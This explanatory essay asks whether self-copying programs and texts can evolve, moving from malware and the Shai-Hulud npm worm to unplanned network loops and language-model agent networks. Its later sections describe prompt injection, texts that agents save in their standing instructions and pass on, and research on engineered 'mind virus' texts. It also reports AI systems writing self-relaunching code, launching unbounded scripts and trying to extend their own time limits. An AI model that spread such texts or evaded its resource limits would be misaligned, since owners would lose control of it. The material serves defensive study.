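None of these sources describes malware that evolved a major new ability in the wild, even though computers have made a great many copies of malware. How strongly, if at all, this suggests that such evolution can't happen depends on how many improved variants those copies should have produced. If malware makes N copies, a fraction *e* of them contain an error, a fraction *v* of those still work, and a fraction *b* of the working ones spread better than the original, the expected number of improved variants is N × *e* × *v* × *b*.

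The expected number of improved copies depends heavily on how often copying errors occur and how many altered copies still work, as two sets of invented figures show. Suppose a program is copied a billion times, with an error in one copy per million. If 1% of the altered copies still work and one in a thousand of those spreads better, the expected number of improvements is 0.01, so seeing none would be no surprise. If one copy in a thousand has an error and half of the altered copies still work, with the same fraction of those spreading better, the expected number is 500. The first set is meant to resemble machine code and the second a macro language that tolerates errors, but nobody seems to have measured the real figures. The real number of copies is also unknown. Bitdefender's 65 million samples are different files, and any one of them may have been copied once or a million times.

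The number of copies can also be a misleading measure of a program's opportunity to evolve, because complex adaptations usually need many generations. A worm with an R of 10 could reach a million machines in six generations. That allows a million chances for a single improvement to arise, but very few chances for one improvement to build on another. Once the worm runs out of vulnerable machines, its lineage stops growing. A slower virus that survives for years might make fewer copies and still have more opportunity to evolve.

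Accidental changes could also go unnoticed. Bontchev gave up treating every variant of the CAP virus as separate because it picked up and lost macros in too many combinations. He and his colleagues instead grouped the variants by their main copying macro. He also warned that antivirus programs could mistake a new virus for the remains of an old one and delete it before any researcher saw it. Even when researchers received a variant, they could mistake a useful accidental change for something a person had written.

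Small improvements could therefore have gone unnoticed. Researchers are much less likely to have missed a strain that evolved a completely new way of breaking into computers and spread widely, since they study successful malware closely. They might still have credited it to an unknown author, but a long series of working intermediate versions would have been a strong clue that it had evolved.

Another possibility is that selection never had enough time. Attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, or about 1,900 a day, according to Iliopoulos and colleagues. An author can add a new method of attack in one step, whereas an evolving virus would have to reach it through a series of working versions. Antivirus companies also update their products, and software makers change the systems that malware depends on. Viruses had been written in Word's old macro language for less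 than two years when Word 97 replaced it. Malware as a whole has changed greatly. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares its history to the way one community of species replaces another, but much of the change came from people writing new malware.

Chess thought macro viruses could evolve in a crude way. For example, an accident might replace a macro that displayed an obvious message with one that did nothing noticeable, and users would then be slower to remove the virus. But he predicted that the most significant new viruses would be the ones people wrote on purpose.

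The lack of evolved malware is thus good evidence that machine-code programs rarely, if ever, develop major new abilities through copying errors. It is weaker evidence about systems that tolerate errors. Within a few years of the first macro viruses, accidents in Word had produced many altered versions that still worked, and we don't know how they would have changed over another twenty years in the same language.

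### Shai-Hulud and the spread of designed worms today

Word's macros are no longer such an easy target, but worms can now spread through software packages. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. People designed the worm and also started the attack, which Trend Micro, a security company, traced to an email disguised as an npm security alert that tricked a developer into giving away login details.

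When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and other credentials. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* explains that the worm used these credentials to publish new, infected versions of packages the developer maintained or had access to. Anyone who installed those packages could spread the worm further, so it didn't depend on a single publisher.

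On 16 September, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave a total of over 500, citing a report by the security company StepSecurity. These are counts of packages, not computers, and one package may have many users or hardly any. Calculating R from them would require knowing which infection led to which.

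Shai-Hulud had better conditions for spreading than a macro virus, but probably worse conditions for evolving. It was written in JavaScript, a scripting language, so its copies didn't have to be valid machine code. But a package registry normally delivers exact copies of a file, and a single syntax error can stop the whole file from running. An accidental change would have to happen while the worm was preparing a new package, and leave both the code and the publishing process working.

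The registry's operators also removed infected packages to interrupt the cycle. They moved to require two-factor authentication when developers publish from their own computers, so that a stolen password would no longer be enough to publish the next copy.

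## Self-sustaining loops among bots and automated systems

Self-sustaining loops, in which activity keeps triggering itself, often arise without anyone designing them, unlike worms, which had authors even when they did more than those authors wanted. A loop can start when two programs that each work as designed set each other off, and it may continue until someone notices. This has happened in computer networks, on Wikipedia and on Amazon, and it now happens among AI agents.

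Most loops resemble fires more than replicators. One can judge how close a loop comes to replication by whether each round passes anything on to the next and whether what it passes on affects how well the loop spreads, both of which natural selection requires.

### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

One of the earliest large loops is also one of the closest to a replicator. It made the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, unusable for several hours on 27 October 1980. Rosen explains the failure in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981).

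The ARPANET's nodes were small computers that directed traffic. At least once a minute, each node sent out a status message listing its working connections and the delay on each. A node that received a new message recorded it and sent a copy to all its neighbours, so the message normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

To stop old messages from circulating, each one carried a sequence number from 0 to 63. The number went up by one with every message from the same node and returned to 0 after 63. Nodes forwarded a message only if its number was "later" than the last one they had accepted from that source. Because the numbers wrapped round, "later" couldn't simply mean "larger". Instead, n was later than m if either of these was true:

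- n was larger than m, by no more than 32;
- n was smaller than m, by more than 32.

On a clock face with 64 positions, this means that n is at most half a turn ahead of m.

During the outage, the nodes' memory was full of status messages from node 50, which was off the network at the time. The messages had only three sequence numbers, which repeated in the order 8, 40, 44. Under the rule, each number was later than the one before it:

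- 40 was later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32, the largest gap allowed.
- 44 was later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4.
- 8 was later than 44, because it was smaller and 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

A node that had accepted 8 would therefore accept and forward 40, then 44, then 8 again. The nodes spent so much time on this that they could no longer keep their ordinary connections working.

Node 50 should have needed two or three minutes to get from message 8 to message 40, with 31 other messages in between, so the two should never have been in circulation together. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so each differs from the one before by a single 1 that has become a 0. The three messages were otherwise identical. Rosen concluded that there had probably been one message, number 44, and that faulty hardware had twice dropped a bit from its number. A neighbour of node 50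 was dropping bits at the time. Nodes checked messages for errors in transit, but when they had to resend a message they rebuilt it from a table in memory, where an error could go unnoticed. Rosen reconstructed this from the contents of the nodes' memory, and he acknowledged that 8 could have been the original.

These messages meet the definition of a replicator. They caused copies of themselves, those copies caused further copies, and later copies kept any change to the sequence number. The changes also affected how well the messages spread. A status message normally stops spreading because each node accepts it only once, so message 44 alone would have crossed the network once and stopped. But with three numbers in a circle, accepting one message made a node ready to accept the next, and the messages never ran out of nodes that would accept them.

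But natural selection had very little variation to act on. Only the sequence number affected spreading, and it had just 64 possible values. None of the three messages could take over, because each was replaced by the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Engineers had also designed status messages for nodes to copy, so the collapse doesn't show a replicator arising from nothing. An accident turned one of these messages into something that nodes couldn't stop copying.

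Restarting individual nodes didn't help, because their neighbours sent them the same messages again. Restarting every node at once would have ended the loop, but the operators controlled the nodes through the network that the loop had disabled. Instead, they sent out a patch that made nodes ignore anything from node 50. They worked out how to restore the network within an hour, but took several more hours to regain control of the nodes.

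To prevent a repeat, Rosen planned to change "no more than 32" to "less than 32" in the rule. 40 would then no longer count as later than 8, and a node that had accepted 8 would reject both of the others. The new rule would still allow other circles, such as 0, 21 and 42, and Rosen warned that he couldn't rule out related problems.

### Loops that inherit nothing

Most loops are much further from replication. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, describe pairs of servers that each treat the other's messages as malformed and so exchange error messages endlessly, much as two mailboxes can exchange automatic replies. An attacker can start the exchange with a single message whose forged return address makes the first server reply to the second. According to CISPA's *Loop DoS*, an announcement from the German research centre where the three work, attackers could abuse an estimated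 300,000 or so internet hosts this way, and even the attacker can't stop a loop once it is running. The estimate covers machines that could take part, not observed loops. If someone altered one of the error messages in transit, the next server would still send its usual error, so the alteration would not be passed on.

Overloaded services can form a loop that does involve copying. When a program gets no answer from a server in time, it usually sends the request again. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 800, and each program tries three times before giving up. If a brief fault makes every request time out, the load rises to 2,400 a second and a long queue forms. By the time the server reaches nearly every request, the program that sent it has stopped waiting, so the retries continue and the server stays overloaded after the fault is gone.

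Such a "retry storm" is what *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) calls a metastable failure, in which a system stays in a bad state after the trigger has passed. The paper reports that these failures caused widespread outages at large internet companies, lasting from minutes to hours, and that the root cause was often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 cases from public incident reports by companies of many sizes. In a 2021 blog post, the engineer Marc Brooker objected that the first paper overstated how new the idea was, since people in control systems, health care and operations research knew such problems well. If he is right, such loops are more common than the computing examples suggest.

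A retry is a copy of a request, and the request's content can affect how many copies are made, because slow requests are more likely to time out. As with spam, though, the copies don't produce further copies. Each program makes its retries from its own original, so if an error altered one copy on the way to the server, the program would still send the unaltered request next time.

Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits, seemed to get into loops that lasted for years. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, counted how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the ten years, while the average human undid other humans' edits 3 times. Most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions, possibly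 because the editions had slightly different naming rules. Two bots following different rules could keep undoing each other's changes, though about a month typically passed between reverts.

The figure of 105 is less striking than it looks, because bots edit far more than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found that the great majority of reverts between bots were routine or even collaborative work. Their example is Addbot, which reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Wikipedia had moved the links between languages to a central database, and a committee of volunteers had approved Addbot to remove the old ones. Addbot ran after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues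 covered, so it doesn't change their numbers, but it shows that a count of reverts can greatly overstate conflict.

Some bots probably kept undoing each other's work, but each bot was restoring the link its own rules required, so none of them inherited anything from another.

### Inheritance without selection

A pricing loop on Amazon did pass prices on from one round to the next. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Two sellers were offering new copies of an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, for more than a million dollars each. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the first seller wanted to undercut the competition slightly, and that the second didn't own a copy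 and would have to buy one to fill an order.

Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, the higher price would take about 51 days to rise from $135 to its peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the second seller's soon fell to $134.97.

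When the first price fell, the second followed, because each price depended on the one before. A change to a price therefore persisted, unlike a change to an automatic mail reply, but it didn't affect how well the price spread. The programs multiplied prices the same way whatever their size, and there were only two listings however high the prices went. Natural selection would have required some prices to spread to more listings than others because of their size.

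A mail-forwarding loop works similarly. If two mailboxes forward everything to each other, a message keeps circulating between them, and any change to its wording carries over to later copies. But the mailboxes would forward any other message in the same way.

### Loops among language-model agents

Language-model agents can pass on much more than a price, because each agent has the other's message in its context when it writes a reply. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that ran on OpenClaw and talked to people and each other on the chat service Discord. A user kept two of the agents talking by stepping in every few messages. The agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them down.

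The researchers then tried to create a real loop. In the first attempt, someone other than its owner asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes. For the second, they designed a task in which every check would alter the file Ash was checking. Ash didn't get stuck, but it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. The confusion lasted about six minutes before Flux ended the conversation.

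The researchers succeeded on the fourth attempt, when they had someone instruct both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The loop was slow, averaging fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, or perhaps ten pages of writing.

The exchange also changed over time. It began with a question about how agents could coordinate, and Ash and Flux then designed a coordination protocol and wrote a "skill" for it, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Later messages clearly built on earlier ones, but their content may not have affected how long the exchange lasted, because the agents had instructions to answer whatever the other wrote. A better test would remove those instructions and compare how many replies different messages get.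 Shapira and colleagues were testing whether agents could waste resources, so they didn't need to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the instructions.

This loop wasn't spontaneous either. People prompted most of what the agents did during the study, and the agents rarely used their scheduled check-ins to work independently, though software bugs may partly explain that. Shapira and colleagues do cite other research that found circular exchanges in seven systems for running several agents together. They also cite work on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user. Such instructions could trap agents in endless loops more than 80% of the time.

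A program written by a language model came closer to being a worm. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses language models to plan experiments, write the code for them and report the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a run in which the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew uncontrollably until someone intervened. The system's designers hadn't asked for this, so it counts as a program that an AI agent wrote unprompted.

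The relaunching code made copies of a running program, but the copies had little scope to evolve. If each new process loaded the same file, it would not have inherited any changes that earlier processes made in memory. Editing the file would have changed every later process, but with only one file, there would have been no competing versions for natural selection to act on.

### Limits on loops

Engineers have dealt with loops for decades and have several ways to stop them. One is a hop limit. Each internet packet carries a counter that every router on its route reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. Similarly, mail servers add a line to each message they handle and reject messages with too many such lines. Hop limits depend on the message keeping its count as it travels, so they don't stop the error-message loops that Pan and colleagues found, where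 each error is a new message with a full counter.

Programs can also detect a loop and stop it. Automatic mail replies are usually marked so that other mail programs won't answer them automatically, and many programs reply to the same sender only once every few days. The ARPANET's sequence numbers similarly let nodes recognise messages they had already handled, but this failed when the numbers were wrong.

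Limits on a program's activity reduce the damage from undetected loops. A program can wait longer after each failed request and give up after a few attempts. Wikipedia's rules usually require bots to wait 10 seconds between edits, and any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. Engineers can also try to find weak points in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build models that predict when a service is vulnerable.

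A limit meant to stop a loop has to cover the activity that keeps the loop going. The ARPANET limited each node to creating a dozen status messages a minute, but during the network's collapse node 50 was creating none. The load came from other nodes forwarding its old messages, and the limit didn't cover forwarding.

Programs must also be unable to change their own resource limits. When the AI Scientist's experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a later version that restricts each experiment's code to reading and writing files in its own directory.

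A replicator could get past some of these protections more easily than an ordinary loop could. If an agent reads a text and repeats it in a new message, that message starts with a full hop count. A filter that looks for exact repeats will miss the text if agents reword it.

Separate budgets for each agent may not be enough either, because every new carrier has its own budget. If each agent can send ten messages, and one message in five gets a new agent to pass the text on, R is 2, and the text can keep spreading even though no agent exceeds its limit. Cutting the limit to four messages would reduce R to 0.8, and the spread would eventually die out. A shared budget would cap the total number of messages whatever R is, but only if it covered every agent the text could reach.

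## Whether networks of language-model agents allow open enough interaction

Operating systems prevent most of the conditions among compiled programs that let self-copying programs take over pools of random code. AI agents run on the same operating systems, but they exchange text, and neither memory protection nor code signing stops one agent from acting on text that another wrote. The more easily text can pass from one agent to another and change what the recipient does, the more closely a network of agents resembles such a pool.

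### How a text passes from agent to agent

Suppose agent A sends agent B a message asking it to write dates with the year first from now on, and to ask any agent it works with to do the same. A person might send a colleague much the same request. If B complies, the text goes through six steps:

1. The software that runs B starts a turn, either because a message has arrived or because a timer has gone off. For the agents in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, the timer goes off about every 30 minutes.
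2. The software puts together B's context. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, part of the program's documentation, lists the files that go into the standing instructions when a session begins. They include the identity file, a file of operating instructions and, if there is one, a long-term memory file. A's message goes into the context too.
3. B's model reads all of this and writes. Nothing outside the context has changed yet.
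4. The software carries out any commands in the model's output. At this point text becomes behaviour.
5. If one of those commands saves the date rule to a file, the text becomes persistent and can outlast the session.
6. B sends the rule to agent C, or C opens a file that B has edited. The rule is now in C's context, and the cycle can start again.

If B garbles the rule as "day first" and C adopts and passes on that version, C has inherited a change, so the rule meets the definition of a replicator.

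B is much more likely to pass on the rule if it saves the rule in its standing instructions. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had saved a text in SOUL.md, the file that holds those instructions, passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file. Agents easily overlooked a text saved elsewhere, and most of the failures came from agents that never mentioned it.

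In a soup, a copier's own instructions write over its partner, but a message from agent A can't write to agent B's files. B's model has to produce the command that does, so whether any copying happens depends on how the model responds to the message.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

Well-written database software keeps instructions and data apart, so if someone types a command into the box for a customer's name, the database won't run it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no such boundary. A model processes everything in its context as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. He thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection for this reason.

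Developers label each stretch of text by its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. But these labels don't reliably stop a model from treating data as instructions. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of how well a model separates the two, and none of the models they tested did well on it. Careful prompting and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

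Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to find out why prompt injection works. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activity as it read identical passages under different labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then gave the model a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as the user's. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored an average of 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, which showed that the model confused the style of a text with its source. Across 1,000 attempts to trick agents into leaking data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

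Some researchers are trying to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates those numbers for data, so the same word has different numbers in data than in an instruction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. The change would help less with a text that has already reached an identity file, because the software treats everything in that file as instructions.

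A text can also keep working as a request after changes that would break a program. An interpreter needs particular symbols in a particular order, whereas a model can respond in much the same way to "ask your colleagues to do this too" and "let the others know", even with a spelling mistake. A message with ten places where any of five wordings would work has nearly ten million working versions.

Some rewording does make a text less effective. When Ye and colleagues rephrased texts that had imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but changing the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An agent that passes on a request in its own words may also leave out the instruction to tell others, which ends the chain.

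### The sceptical case

Real agents probably can't interact nearly as freely as programs in a soup, because an agent normally has a job to do and its owner decides which tools it can use, how much it can spend and when to reset it.

Most agents also seem to have little contact with one another. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and classed 93.5% of them as a low-activity periphery. Contact didn't seem to change agents much either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook agents interacted extensively, but each kept developing in its own way and no shared influences lasted. Much of the activity may not have been independent, since Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that the site was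 largely people operating fleets of bots.

A handful of companies supply most of the leading models, and they can filter out a troublesome text or retrain their models to ignore it. A text that arises by chance is also unlikely to contain a request to copy it, because most sentences contain no request at all.

### How the objections fare against deployed systems

Having work to do protects agents against self-copying texts mainly by distracting them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with coding tasks often turned to their project files and forgot to pass a text on. An agent that wakes on a timer and finds nothing to do lacks this protection. Distraction probably also works less well against a text that is part of the job, such as a rule about dates.

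An agent can carry the date rule if it can edit its own files and send messages. Owners are unlikely to take these abilities away, because the agent needs them to remember things and work with others. OpenClaw lets agents edit files and run commands unless the owner restricts these tools, and its sandbox is optional. Stricter limits could work well. David C recommends a rule, from an online discussion between two developers, that a model handling someone's text should have only that person's privileges. B could then read A's message but couldn't edit SOUL.md afterwards, because A has no right to edit it. The objection therefore holds where software outside the model enforces the limits, but not where owners rely on the model to follow them.

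**Resets.** Clearing an agent's context doesn't remove what it has saved. If an agent adds the date rule to a shared code repository's guidelines, every agent that later works on the project may read it. OpenClaw also loads "skills" from several folders, so a skill that one agent writes can shape later sessions. But like a software package, a skill replicates only if agents that have installed it publish it or get others to install it. Resets still stop any text that no agent has saved, and restoring an agent's files from a clean copy also removes text saved in them.

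The many quiet agents on Moltbook limit the spread of a text less than they seem to, because a spreading text is more likely to reach well-connected agents. In an invented network of 1,000 agents, 65 have 50 contacts each and the other 935 have one. If the links are random, about 39 of each busy agent's 50 contacts are also busy. If a carrier has a one in five chance of passing the text to each contact, one busy carrier would produce nearly eight more, and the text would spread quickly among the busy agents while most of the network did nothing. Calculating R, the number of new carriers per carrier, from the network's average of about 4.2 contacts would give only 0.84 and wrongly suggest that the text would die out.

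Copiers also took over in a soup with limited contact. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged 32,400 programs on a grid and let each interact only with programs up to two squares away. The copiers took over more slowly than when any program could interact with any other.

Public boards let agents interact with strangers, and one post can have many readers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks in the site's first 72 hours. A lot of the text there was evidently meant to direct agents, but an instruction to upvote a post, for example, doesn't make agents copy the instruction.

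The low number of interactions remains an obstacle. If all 90,704 agents had woken every 30 minutes, they would have had about 4.4 million turns a day. At that rate, they would have needed eight months to match the roughly one billion pairings in one long run of the 2024 soup, and most of the agents were hardly active.

Having few model providers makes self-copying texts easier both to spread and to stop. Thousands of agents may run the same model, so a text that works on one has a good chance of working on the rest. But the provider can also fix all of those agents at once by fixing the model. This works for models that run on a company's own servers, but much less well for models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.5, which runs two of the agents that Bau Lab describes.

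The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Anthropic tested whether malicious agents could copy AI models onto cheap internet-connected devices. Anthropic warned that there would be "no centralized point to shut off". The tests concerned deliberate replication, and small models couldn't yet do this reliably. But an unplanned text circulating among models on people's own devices would also be hard to stop, because no provider could filter it for everyone.

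People often write texts that ask to be copied. Emails ask readers to forward them to their teams, and many software licences require anyone who copies the code to include the licence. Language models learn from text of this kind. An agent that writes a rule for a project also has a practical reason to add that other agents should follow it, so a request for copying can arise from ordinary work rather than by accident.

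A request to pass on a rule is far from enough for sustained spread. A request such as "tell the team" can end once the team has been told, and agents may drop it when they rephrase the rule. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents write such requests unprompted or how many hops they last, so R, the average number of new copies each copy leads to, could easily be far below 1.

### When a model can write the copier

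Comparing agents with soups could also make agents seem safer than they are. No copier arose by chance in the SUBLEQ soups, but researchers who understood the language wrote one by hand. Agents can also draw on understanding, so the rarity of copiers among random strings may be a poor guide to how often agents would write one.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model revise texts to spread better without losing their message. The revised texts told readers to copy parts of them word for word, a version of the quine, which is a program that prints its own source code. The model came up with this method itself, though people had set the goal.

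Agents can also have ordinary reasons to make things last. Bau Lab reports that when a restart removed software its agents' browsers needed, the agents reinstalled it and wrote a script to prevent the problem from recurring, without anyone telling them how. The script did not copy itself, but an agent trying to make a rule survive resets might save it in several places and ask other agents to keep it too.

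Agents can also stop a text from spreading because they understand it. Some of the models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested refused to pass on a text because it looked like a worm, whereas nothing in a soup of programs recognises a copier. Agents that had a warning about such texts sometimes persuaded an agent carrying one to delete it. A harmless working rule would be less likely to arouse suspicion, so if an unplanned text spreads among agents, it may well look like routine advice.

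Knierim and colleagues found in their soups that even a well-written self-copying program needs contact with other programs to spread. Agents may not need a soup's enormous number of random trials, but a text still needs enough agents that will read it, save it and pass it on.

| Condition | Random-code soup | Ordinary software | Agent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string can run | Yes, though most do nothing useful | No for compiled programs; scripts and macros are more open | Models can read any text and may act on it |
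| Patterns can overwrite each other | Freely | Rarely, because of memory protection and file permissions | Indirectly; the receiving agent's model has to make the change |
| A copier is short | Usually a few instructions, but 60 bytes in SUBLEQ | Long for compiled programs, sometimes one command in a script | Perhaps a sentence, if the model complies |
| Errors are survivable | Yes | Seldom for compiled programs, more often for macros | Usually, unless rewording drops the request to copy |
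| Interactions are very many | About a billion pairings in a long run | Untried code almost never gets to run and alter other programs | Far fewer, and mostly among a small active minority |
| Nothing cleans up | True | False; systems routinely delete leftovers | Partly true; context disappears, but saved files remain |
| How a copier could arise | Blind chance | Blind chance, or a person writes one | A model could write one, but could also recognise and refuse one |

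## Text that settles into copying itself in closed loops of language models

A language model that reads its own output in a loop, with no tools, files or task, is the closest text equivalent of a random-code soup. Text in such loops often settles into repeating itself, which some researchers call self-replication. Much of this repetition probably comes from the model's own tendencies, though a few published examples look like real copying.

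### A model that reads only its last message

Stenzel and colleagues' simplest set-up was the "monologue", in which a model's reply became its entire next input and the model had no memory of anything earlier. They tested three small models: a version of Qwen 1.5 with half a billion weights, TinyDolphin with 1.1 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. Each model ran 15 times with different random seeds, starting from text that a model had written with no input.

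A text counted as self-replicating if it appeared word for word at least four times at regular intervals. Other texts could appear in between, so a model that alternated between two messages also qualified. Qwen took a median of 13 steps to start repeating in this way, and TinyDolphin took 21. Mistral took 191 steps on average. It often repeated a text a few times and then changed some words, because every step used a new random seed. Mistral was the largest model, but the three models also had different training, so size may not be why it took longest.

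The published examples, which Stenzel and colleagues admit are cherry-picked, are mostly polite exchanges. Given a random string of letters and numbers, TinyDolphin replied that it didn't understand. By the seventh message it was alternating between thanks and offers of help. Mistral started with the question of whether AI will take over the world, and 120 steps later it was still producing messages that agreed with the previous ones about "ethical collaboration". It kept swapping words such as "essential" and "vital", which Stenzel and colleagues attribute to training that makes models rephrase their input.

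These are weak models by current standards. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with stronger ones, though other researchers have put newer models into similar loops.

### Repeating without copying

If M(x) is the model's reply to a text x, a text that repeats at every step is a fixed point, meaning that M(x) = x. A model that answers "How can I help?" to every text has that sentence as a fixed point, but it never copies anything. If a second model repeats every text it reads, the same sentence is a fixed point, as is every other text, and the model copies all of them. To distinguish these models, one has to know how they reply to texts other than x, especially slightly altered versions of it.

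The examples from the monologues happen to show that a phrase can recur without being copied. TinyDolphin's second message included the words "feel free to ask and I'll be happy to help". Its third message didn't, but its fourth did. TinyDolphin could see only the third message when it wrote the fourth, so it must have produced the words again without copying them. Qwen did the same with a whole sentence offering to assist with "your project", which disappeared for one message and then came back unchanged.

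These phrases are attractors, at least in part. A model trained to be a helpful assistant offers help in response to almost anything, including its own offers of help. Stenzel and colleagues define self-replicating prompts as prompts that cause any model receiving them to produce something similar, and the polite phrases may well meet that definition. They also write that some patterns established themselves "by urging other agents to repeat them", but none of the monologue texts they print includes a request to repeat it.

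Stenzel and colleagues generated starting texts by running the models with no input, but they set this arrangement aside because it allowed no interaction between texts. If the same offers of help were common in those unprompted texts, that would be strong evidence of an attractor, but they don't report this comparison.

### A soup of five texts

The second set-up was closer to the artificial-life experiments. Stenzel and colleagues kept a population of five texts. At each step they chose one text at random, gave it to either Qwen or TinyDolphin along with another text as context, and replaced the chosen text with the model's reply.

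The texts became nearly identical but never settled on one exact version. The number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another levelled off at about two. It reached zero only once, and only for one of the two texts the model had read. The remaining difference came from formatting: TinyDolphin put a blank space at the start of everything it wrote, while Qwen removed trailing spaces and added a line break at the end. Both models produced the same content, typically advice about a balanced lifestyle or an offer of help, but each kept restoring its own format. An attractor behaves the same way when someone alters its output, but here the other model made the changes.

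A run with all three models began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages. TinyDolphin replied in English whatever the input language, so the other languages soon disappeared. After hundreds of steps, the models' messages were about a mistake in a piece of CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. TinyDolphin twice wrote a message beginning "The CSS code you provided is referencing the wrong property". Mistral then received one of these messages and produced the same opening, word for word.

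This looks like copying, because a model is very unlikely to produce a complaint about that particular mistake unprompted, and the sentence passed between two models with different training. It is the study's best candidate for a replicator, though the evidence is a few lines from one run.

Even so, the sentence's wording may have made no difference to how well it spread. Mistral might have repeated any text it found in that position.

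### Conversations between two copies of one model

The best-known case of text settling down in a loop comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the two instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained Claude to behave this way.

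Anthropic counted words in 200 such conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times. The conversations had no contact with one another, so the theme can't have been copied between them. Conversations that started very differently could also reach the same state. In automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations did so within 50 turns.

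In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander suggests that Claude has a slight tendency toward such topics, and that the tendency accumulates when Claude talks to itself. Each instance replies to a message that already leans that way, and leans a little further. This would explain the pattern without anything replicating. There is also mathematical work on how repeated transmission brings out a model's biases.

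Copying may still have happened within individual conversations. A spiral emoji appeared in 33 of the 200 conversations, and the average across all 200 was 15 per conversation, or about 3,000 in total. A single conversation contained 2,725 of these, and the other 32 averaged about nine each. If the spirals reflected only a general preference of the model's, they would probably be spread more evenly. More likely, once the conversation contained many spirals, each instance continued the pattern. The theme would then be an attractor and the spirals copies, though they could not spread outside that conversation.

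The setup also prolonged these conversations. When Anthropic let the instances end the exchange at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any emojis or silence. Many loops probably run long enough to reach a strange state only because the software keeps prompting the models for another reply.

### Newer models settle differently

If models differ in their biases, their conversations should settle in different places. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of later Anthropic tests, lists the most common topic for several Claude models. Sonnet 4's was consciousness, in about 72% of conversations, while Opus 4.6's was "performativity" and Haiku 4.5's was the conversation itself. Consciousness was also the most common topic for Opus 4, but in only about 35% of conversations. This needn't contradict the earlier figure of 90% to 100%, because a conversation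 can touch on consciousness and mainly be about something else. *Section 7*, from the same summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview most often settled on uncertainty. More than half of its conversations ended in coherent loops of commentary on the conversation, without the bliss or emojis.

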